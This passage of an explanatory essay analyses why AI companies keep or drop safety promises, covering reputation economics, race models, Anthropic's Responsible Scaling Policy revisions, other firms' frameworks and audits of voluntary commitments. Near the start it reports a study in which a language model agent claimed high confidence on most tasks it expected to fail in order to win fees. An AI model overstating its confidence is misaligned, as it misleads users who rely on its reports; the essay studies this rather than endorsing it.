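Klein and Leffler considered the extreme case in which everyone knows the firm's last year of business. The firm will cheat that year whatever the premium, because it has no later sales to lose. Customers therefore won't pay a premium that year, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. This argument requires customers to know a date by which the firm will be gone. If they know only that it won't last forever, promises can still hold. Nobody knows when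 an AI race would end, so promises should weaken as the expected end gets closer, without all of them collapsing at once.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studied a similar temptation in AI agents. In its two-period game, an agent knows how likely it is to succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence to a user, who then decides whether to hire it. A hired agent earns its fee even if it fails. The paper proved that an agent that cares enough about the immediate fee does best by exaggerating its confidence.

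They also proved that complete honesty can't last in this game. If users were sure that the agent always told the truth, they would regard every failure as an honest mistake, so the agent could lie without consequence. In their experiment, a language model playing the agent claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Managers may behave differently from a model in an artificial game. But the point about honest mistakes seems to apply to companies too, since the company with the cleanest reputation is most likely to get the benefit of the doubt after an accident.

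### Doubts about a company's character

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a known end date need not destroy a reputation. Their best-known example is a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market would. But if competitors suspect that the owner might enjoy price wars, even an owner who doesn't will wage them against early competitors so that later ones remain unsure. Arghal and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that uncertainty about a player's type can encourage that player to mimic another type.

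An invented example shows how much a little doubt about a company's motives can matter. Customers know that an AI company will close in four years. They see a 20% chance that it is principled and will always keep its promise; otherwise it is an opportunist. Each year they pay a premium of $100 million multiplied by the chance that it will keep the promise that year. Breaking the promise brings in $45 million, but customers always find out and never pay a premium again. The company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

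| Year | Chance that the company is principled, as customers see it | Chance that an opportunist keeps the promise | Premium ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 20% | 75% | 80 |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 50 |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 50 |

In year 4 an opportunist has no future premium to lose, so it breaks the promise. In year 3 the coming premium of $50 million is worth $45 million, exactly what cheating would bring in, so an opportunist does equally well by keeping or breaking the promise. If opportunists kept the promise more often than the table shows, keeping it would raise customers' trust less, and the next year's premium would be too small to justify doing so. In year 1 the coming premium of $80 million is worth $72 million, more than cheating would bring in, so every opportunist keeps the promise.

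If customers had been certain from the start that the company was an opportunist, they would never have paid it a premium. A 20% chance that the company is principled is enough to make an opportunist always keep its promise in the first year.

Customers learn nothing from that perfect conduct, however, because both types keep the promise. Their estimate rises only after years 2 and 3, when some opportunists would have broken it. A single promise kept when little business remained is stronger evidence of a company's character than a long clean record from a time when it had much future business to protect.

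### Reputations shared by an industry

So far we have assumed that customers know which company broke its promise. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell which firm made a product, one firm's poor quality costs every firm in the industry future sales. Suppose five AI companies share a reputation, and a breach by any of them costs the group $90 million in lost trust, divided equally. The company that broke its promise loses only $18 million, so it would break the promise for a gain of $50 million. Its incentive to keep the promise is as weak as if it bore the whole loss but customers noticed only one breach in five.

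A shared reputation also gives careful companies less reason to keep their promises. If there is a 20% chance each year that a scandal elsewhere will wipe out everyone's premium, a company with a δ of 0.9 should count next year at only 0.72. Its loss from breaking its own promise then falls from 90 to about 26.

In Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputations, buyers see each group member's record only imperfectly, so they judge the member partly by the group's record. New members can suffer for their predecessors' conduct long after those predecessors have left. Distrust can then sustain itself. If customers assume that every firm in an industry is careless and pay nothing extra for care, a newcomer has little reason to be careful, and its conduct confirms their assumption.

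AI companies have their own reputations and also share one. People know whether they are using ChatGPT or Claude, so that company probably gets much of the blame for a bad answer. But YouGov found that Britons had a low opinion of AI firms as a group, and few people could say which developer has the better testing program. A careful company therefore benefits if someone checks its rivals. It also has a reason to set itself apart publicly, for example by refusing a contract that the others accept.

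### Three models of trust in AI

Several recent papers apply this kind of reasoning directly to AI. The three below are theoretical. They use assumed numbers or general formulas, and none tests its predictions on data about real customers or developers. Two use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that have been earning more, without having to work out the best plan in advance.

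#### Users who stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a decision to check less often. In its model, developers make either safe or unsafe AI, and users choose among five strategies: always use the product; never use it; check every time and stop using it after unsafe conduct; check less after several safe rounds; or stop using it and check less after several unsafe rounds.

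In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from a user who adopts its product, pays 0.5 to make it safe, and pays a penalty of as little as 0.1 if it is unsafe. A safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. The cost of checking varies between simulations.

With a user who never checks, the developer earns 3.5 per round from a safe product and 3.9 from an unsafe one. With a user who checks, the unsafe product sells only in the first of ten rounds, so it earns an average of 0.39 per round. The safe product therefore earns more even if only one user in eight checks and the rest never do. But the users who never check get this protection without paying to check, so users have a reason to stop checking once developers behave well.

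When the cost of checking was low, developers in the simulations came to act safely even though the penalty was lower than the cost of safety. At a checking cost of 0.5, safe behaviour rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and eventually nobody used the product. In another version, where users learned by trial and error, safe behaviour persisted at higher checking costs because some users kept checking.

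The mathematical analysis found three stable outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that everybody uses, and safe AI that everybody uses. The last is stable only if the penalty for unsafe conduct exceeds the cost of safety.

The model assumes that anyone who pays to check learns the truth. This is optimistic for AI, where an ordinary user can't find out, even by paying, whether a developer ran its tests properly. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out incidents that are only partly visible and differences in users' ability to check.

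#### Journalists as watchdogs

Users can also rely on others to check developers for them. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users can choose between two news outlets. One investigates developers and is usually right about which are safe, but costs something to follow. The other is free but right no more often than chance. Users can also ignore the news and always adopt or always refuse.

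In a typical setting, a developer earns 0.4 per adoption and pays 0.1 for safety, while a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. If all users follow a news outlet that is right 90% of the time, a safe developer earns 0.26 on average and an unsafe one 0.04. If the outlet is right only 60% of the time, the unsafe developer earns slightly more, 0.16 against 0.14. Imperfect journalism can therefore make safety the more profitable choice, but 60% accuracy is too low in this setting.

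Here again, the market can cycle. Once good reporting has made developers safe, users stop paying for news and adopt every product, so unsafe developers return and good reporting becomes valuable again. Whether the cycle continues depends partly on the starting mixture. In one pair of simulations, it continued when half of developers were safe at the start, but when 45% were, the market collapsed into unsafe products that nobody used. Of more than a million starting mixtures, 38.6% ended in that collapse. In smaller simulated populations, where players occasionally tried something new at random, the market could recover.

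The paper opens with real cases in which media coverage changed a company's conduct. Google adjusted its AI search summaries after one suggested putting glue on pizza, and OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticizing it after Vox reported on them. A screenshot or a leaked contract could prove these stories. Evidence that a company tested a model carelessly is harder to get, so outlets may be least accurate about the promises that matter most.

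The model also assumes that outlets are unbiased, that each user follows only one, and that an unsafe product harms only the person using it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a precursor to this model, treats commentators as self-interested. They gain standing when they are right, lose it when they are wrong, and may decide that investigating isn't worth the expense.

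#### Who pays for a safer model

Many people use AI through another company's product and never deal with the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, it damages the agency's reputation but not the developer's. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates an access fee with each agency separately, and the agencies decide how much to spend on further safety training.

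The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because part of what each gains from having fewer accidents comes at its rivals' expense. The developer, however, may spend too little. Suppose a $20 million improvement would save each of ten agencies $3 million, or $30 million in total. If the developer can collect only half of that in fees, it gets $15 million, which is less than the improvement costs, so it doesn't make it. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but each negotiates alone.

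Making the developer liable for accidents doesn't necessarily increase safety spending. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and spends the same on safety. New liability can increase safety spending, but it also reduces the profits that pay for it.

Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors that more training data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't let one business drive the others out of the market.

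One of its results seems to contradict Klein and Leffler. Tsoy argues that adding rival developers would lower access fees without changing how much developers spend on safety, whereas in Klein and Leffler's market thin profits lead firms to cheat. The results differ because Tsoy's agencies know how much safety training a model has had when they negotiate the fee, so they don't have to rely on the developer's promise. When customers must take a developer's word for the training, Klein and Leffler's argument applies, and a price war is dangerous because it gives the developer a reason to cheat.

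## Written safety frameworks and what happens when rivals do not match them

Even a company with a good reputation may give up a safety promise if keeping it would let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 for removing the best-known clause in any company's safety framework, a pledge to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The clause was nearly two and a half years old, and Anthropic had already loosened it once.

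### The pledge of 2023

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help much in causing a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic listed the security measures required before training a level 3 model and the protections against misuse required before releasing one.

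Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the models it was able to build. It would test a model every three months, and also each time the model's effective computing power (which accounts for better training methods) grew fourfold. The tests would trigger slightly below the level of concern, to limit how far training could overshoot it between tests. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock away its weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

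These rules made almost no allowance for what rivals did. According to a footnote, the fact that competitors' models posed a similar risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do so. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

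### A wider escape clause

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the main promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it replaced the emergency exception with a much broader one, again in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its requirements if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that its own model would then add only a small risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

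Suppose a competitor released a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with only flimsy filters to prevent it. The 2023 text would have required Anthropic to hold back a similar model until its own level 3 protections were ready, but the 2024 text allowed it to release the model with weaker protections. Relaxing the protections no longer required a rogue state, and Anthropic could now justify it with an argument it had rejected in 2023.

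The 2024 version also gave managers more discretion if safeguards were late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. Anthropic would withdraw a model or delete its weights only in the "unlikely event" that such measures fell short. It would still pause training if a new model matched the capabilities of one that needed level 3 security before that security was ready.

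In May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the headline promise word for word. That month Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections for the first time and narrowed the security part of the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but the timing is a reason for doubt, because the change made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

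### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Its chief executive and board approved the new version unanimously, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's summary of a TIME report.

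In this separation, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It also dropped the expectation that it would protect future models against theft by governments' hackers, which is now only a recommendation for the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, lists some less noticed losses. Anthropic no longer promises to make an affirmative case for safety once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, and it has removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation.

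Anthropic still promises to maintain its level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters on dangerous requests, controls on who is exempt from those filters, and security for the model weights. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer and the channel for staff to report violations. However, Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even these remaining commitments.

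The new version added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its own staff use, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The roadmap is a public list of goals, such as getting better at finding flaws in its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. The goals aren't binding. Anthropic grades its own progress and risks only embarrassment if it misses one.

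In its announcement, Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite besides competition. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the same tests don't show that the risk is high. Stronger models have come out before longer laboratory studies could finish. American politics had also turned toward competitiveness. And some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND, for example, describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the future levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

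Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, gives a more uncomfortable reason for it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the abilities that would have triggered a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. His account deserves more weight than most company statements because it reflects badly on the company. A developer that is penalized for an alarming test result has a reason not to find one. One remedy is to remove the penalty, and another would be to let someone else run the test.

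### Why one company's restraint may fail

The argument about competition is older than any of these policies. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its care. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, a number between 0 and 1.

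Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one is ahead by 0.2. If they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), the leader must limit its care to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it took more care, the other team could overtake it and still take some care itself. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader can raise its care to 0.5, because the other team would rather lose to a fairly careful leader than win by being reckless. At that enmity, a leader ahead by 0.4 or more could be perfectly careful.

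In this model, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams and, surprisingly, when teams know more about everyone's skill. A team that knows it is only just ahead has a strong reason to cut corners.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, describes safety spending as a collective action problem in which companies may all prefer that everyone is careful, but each is tempted to be less careful than the rest. The invented payoffs below show this temptation for two companies, A and B.

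| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A drops its safeguards** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B keeps its safeguards, company A gets a payoff of 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its safeguards, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 otherwise. So A does better by dropping its safeguards whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their safeguards. An unconditional promise by A to keep its safeguards doesn't help, because B then gets 4 by dropping its own.

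A **conditional commitment**, a promise that binds only if competitors act in a stated way, can do better. Suppose A promises to keep its safeguards if B does and to drop them if B doesn't, and A can see what B is doing. If B keeps its safeguards, A does too, and B gets 3. If B drops them, A follows and B gets only 1, so B now does best by keeping them. B also needs to be able to check on A, since A could still gain a point by breaking its promise, unless the damage to its reputation would outweigh that gain.

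If A can't see what B does, the promise achieves nothing. A has to act on a guess, and B's choice doesn't affect the guess, so B drops its safeguards as before. But verification needn't be perfect. If A would discover a breach one time in three, dropping the safeguards gives B an average payoff of 3 (a one-third chance of 1 and a two-thirds chance of 4), the same as keeping them. If the chance of discovery is any higher, B does better by keeping them, provided that A finds out before B has gained much of a lead.

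A company that makes its safeguards depend on its competitors' also needs a rule for when it can't tell what they are doing. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its rule. It used to start from strong safeguards and lower them only if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them only if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

In the two-company example, suppose A learns the truth only 20% of the time. B then drops its safeguards under either rule. Under the old rule, A keeps its own safeguards in the other 80% of cases and gets an average of 0.2, while B gets 3.4. Under the new rule, both get 1. If A instead learns the truth half the time, B keeps its safeguards under either rule, but under the new rule A still drops its own half the time. Anthropic's reversal protects it from careless competitors it can't observe, but it risks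 racing against careful ones.

Company A needs to know about the safeguards of its rival, B. In the 2013 model, learning about B's skill made matters worse. A company that publishes impressive test scores but little about its precautions is giving its rivals the wrong kind of information.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five factors that make cooperation easier, four of which correspond to payoffs in the table. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain more from everyone being careful (the 3s), lose less by being careful alone (the 0), gain less by exploiting others (the 4), and would be worse off in a race (the 1s). Regulation that fined careless developers, for example, would lower the 4.

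Karnofsky doubts that the real situation has this structure. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If B thinks the danger is exaggerated and values an open race at 3.5, it prefers the race even to everyone holding back, and no promise by A will change that. Karnofsky doesn't name the companies he has in mind, so outsiders can't check his claim.

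### Anthropic's promises about its rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, took effect on July 8, 2026. The conditional commitments that partly replaced the old pledge are in an appendix, which presents them as three scenarios.

The two stronger promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically and automated research is a likely cause. "Dramatically" means making two years' worth of otherwise expected progress in one. If models would normally become nine times more powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better methods, they would have to become 81 times more powerful instead. The July revision made clear that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it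 would have been far slower without AI's help.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic then promises to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The 2013 model supports this promise, since a team with a large lead can be careful and still stay ahead. But the evidence would be very hard to get. Anthropic would need to know what OpenAI, Google and others were training and using privately, which it can't learn from the scores of their released models. The promise is also easier to end than to trigger, because it takes effect only with clear evidence of a lead and ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant.

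The second scenario is that **competitors have strong safety measures**. This scenario applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection and to delay as long as that takes. Detailed safety reports backed by outside inspection might provide this evidence for some companies, but the promise does not apply if even one developer is careless or publishes nothing.

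In the third scenario, **general upleveling**, a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. This scenario applies to any model, and evidence of a better safeguard is obtainable because companies often publish technical accounts of their safeguards. Anthropic promises only to make a "significant effort" to catch up, not necessarily to delay anything.

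None of the scenarios covers a close race against a careless rival, when a company would be most tempted to cut corners and the 2023 pledge would have mattered most. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

Karnofsky thinks that "both the downsides and upsides of this content are pretty low" in the appendix. He regards it as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, because it is hard to know what safeguards competitors have or what their unreleased models can do. He argues that a rule obliging Anthropic to pause even without proof that rivals were careful could commit it to a major sacrifice that nobody thought wise. But he thinks such promises could prevent a race to the bottom if all the main companies made them and shared evidence about their own safety.

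### What other companies' frameworks allow

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have published frameworks since Anthropic's first, and several of those frameworks also include provisions for less careful rivals. OpenAI added the most explicit of these provisions to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

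The last condition prevents OpenAI from being the worst in the industry, but OpenAI could meet it by being only slightly better than a reckless company. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would determine how strict the others had to be.

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the frameworks that five other companies published in 2025. All six companies can revise their frameworks at any time.

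| Company and framework | What stops a release | Who decides | Can rivals' conduct loosen the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, Responsible Scaling Policy | Weak safeguards on a highly capable model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all such rivals are careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Yes. A careless rival can cancel the promise to delay |
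| **OpenAI**, Preparedness Framework | Inadequate safeguards on a model with high capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the oversight of a board committee | Yes, under the clause described above |
| **Google DeepMind**, Frontier Safety Framework | No adequate safety case for a model that has reached a critical capability level | Internal governance bodies | Yes. Google may make its own protections depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
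| **Meta**, Frontier AI Framework | A high or critical risk that remains after safeguards. Development also stops if the risk is critical | Senior leaders | Indirectly. The critical level depends on what the model uniquely makes possible |
| **Microsoft**, Frontier Governance Framework | A risk that Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce. Development also pauses | Executive officers or their delegates | Indirectly. Microsoft considers what the model adds to tools that are already available |
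| **xAI**, Risk Management Framework | Missing fixed test targets, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions | A named owner is responsible for each risk | Not through the targets, which are fixed numbers |

At Meta and Microsoft, a rival's release can indirectly lower a model's assessed risk, because the companies consider how much the model adds to what is already available. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, a second model with the same ability adds little, so it counts as less dangerous than it would have a month earlier. This effect is easy to overlook because the company doesn't have to invoke an exception or announce anything. Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided it by comparing its models with what people could find online in 2023, a baseline that competitors' later releases don't change.

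One reasonable argument for the moving baseline is that withholding one more model protects nobody if a dangerous ability really is available everywhere. But if two companies each release a model because the other is about to, each can truthfully say that its own release added little risk, even though neither model would be available if both had waited.

The closest equivalent among Chinese developers is a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines at which a developer should suspend development or release. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a shorter and more general set of safety commitments in December 2024. Such general commitments would hardly give Anthropic the "strong evidence" that its second scenario requires.

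### Was Anthropic right to drop the pledge?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Futurism also quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar doubts about whether one company could slow down without regulation.

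Karnofsky thinks the new policy is better for safety. He believes the old one worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable. He credits it with making the company block dangerous biology and chemistry requests far more reliably than it otherwise would have, because many departments had to cooperate and nobody wanted to be the reason for missing a public goal. He thought the later targets were so far out of reach that the company could only try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline wouldn't come soon.

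Karnofsky argues that a pause might also have backfired. Anthropic would have had to stop as soon as it could no longer show that its models were safe, possibly years before it could show anyone else that they were dangerous. Outsiders would have thought the company deluded, and its competitors would have found it easier to recruit and raise money.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but later accepted it with reservations. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and then use the escape clause, or drop the pledge openly and add other measures. They preferred the last. But they think a real pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, which a Risk Report is unlikely to do. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything in return. They argue that if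 only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to admit the change early than to break the pledge on the day it applied. But people had relied on the pledge, and Mowshowitz thought that abandoning it would make it harder for people to trust Anthropic and for AI companies and governments to cooperate. The change was also a reminder of an earlier disappointment. Some people had decided whether to support Anthropic on the understanding that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It later did, and Mowshowitz saw no sign that anyone at the company had corrected them. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment" for plans it is free to change. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, and saw the old pledge as a veneer that Anthropic had dropped.

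Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism. He points out that the policy always allowed for revision, but he holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He objects to treating every loosened promise as dishonorable, because companies would then be afraid to correct their mistakes. But fear of a bad reaction also gave the pledge its force, because outsiders have no reason to rely on a company's next promise if it could drop the last one without losing trust.

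The critics and defenders disagree less than they seem to about what Anthropic would have done. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading company would pause alone for long because of such a policy, and Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely. If they are right, the pledge required little of Anthropic until it applied, and Anthropic withdrew it before then. An insincere company would have done the same, but so might a sincere one that had come to think a pause would do harm. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives than about the value of similar pledges elsewhere, such as Microsoft's promise to pause if it can't reduce a risk.

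Anthropic's openness counts somewhat in its favor. It could have kept the pledge and quietly decided that no model had crossed the threshold, and outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise.

Karnofsky has written a private document on the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and he may publish a version of it. Publishing it wouldn't bind the company, but outsiders could tell whether those circumstances had arrived and what Anthropic then did.

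## Who checks whether promises are kept

In the earlier example of a company tempted to drop a safeguard, reputation was enough to stop it only if others noticed at least five out of every nine breaches. Nobody knows what proportion of broken AI safety promises is noticed, and attempts to measure compliance have mostly measured something else.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included attacking their own models to find flaws, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting what their models could and couldn't do. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

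In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as closely as possible to the original text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stores its weights securely, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits which staff can access the weights. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if it had published good enough evidence itself by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

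The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but many got full marks because they made no models that generate either. The eight that did averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because it scores Palantir at zero in the first and 100% in the second. Scores were also low, at 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because a company that offers rewards has every reason to advertise them.

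The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership may help a little, because the forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. It also raises scores directly, since companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the forum. But the members are also the big developers for which the White House wrote the commitments, while some of the other ten hardly train models at all. All six members were among the first seven companies to sign, but early signing doesn't explain the gap by itself, since the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%.

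### What a disclosure score leaves out

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Under this rubric, a company that protected its weights very well but never described how would score zero for security, while one that described mediocre precautions in detail could score full marks. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, DeepSeek, which was not in the White House group, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to mount cyberattacks, but has not published the results. Those tests would have earned it no points on the rubric.

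The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies also got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell those models.

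So a low score is poor evidence that a company is careless, and better evidence that outsiders still couldn't tell more than a year after most of the companies had signed. The companies' own claims of success don't help much. Wang and colleagues rejected Meta's claim that it had met the commitment to share safety information with other companies and governments by releasing documents to the public. They also rejected Salesforce's claim, which cited a reward program that the company did not say covered its AI systems. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and suggest that companies could report on their progress after six months.

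It is simpler to check whether a promised document exists. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more made the same promise later. When the deadline arrived, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed eight companies with published policies on its news page, *Updates*. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had none. Williams and Freund's 2026 count of 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, suggests that the remaining signatories had still not published theirs. These companies clearly broke a public promise with a set deadline, and they seem to have faced very few consequences.

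The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tries to grade safety more broadly. For its AI Safety Index, it collects public documents and companies' survey answers, which a panel of outside experts uses to assign letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of much more powerful AI.

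The index's publisher wants AI development to slow down, so a skeptic may wonder whether any leading developer could get an A. The experts also have no agreed grading scale, so a C+ may mean different things to different experts. In addition, the index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The index and the White House study put the same three companies on top, but that is weak confirmation because both drew on much the same company documents.

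### A warning from the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried something similar in the late 1980s. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American manufacturers' association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They reported their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

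Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the federal government. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than other chemical companies, and may have reduced them more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and line of business were also more likely to join.

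King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of sanctions. Members benefited from the program's good name even if they had changed nothing, so a dirty company could improve its image by doing little more than signing. The program's supporters had hoped that peer pressure and shared norms would be enough without sanctions.

The AI results look better, since Frontier Model Forum members outscored the other companies. But because AI has no equivalent of the emissions register that let King and Lenox count tons of chemicals, Wang and colleagues could count only documents. Responsible Care members would probably have done well too if someone had graded them on their published environmental policies. For outsiders to learn more about an AI company than they can from its documents, someone independent has to inspect the company itself.

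### Reviews of companies' own risk reports

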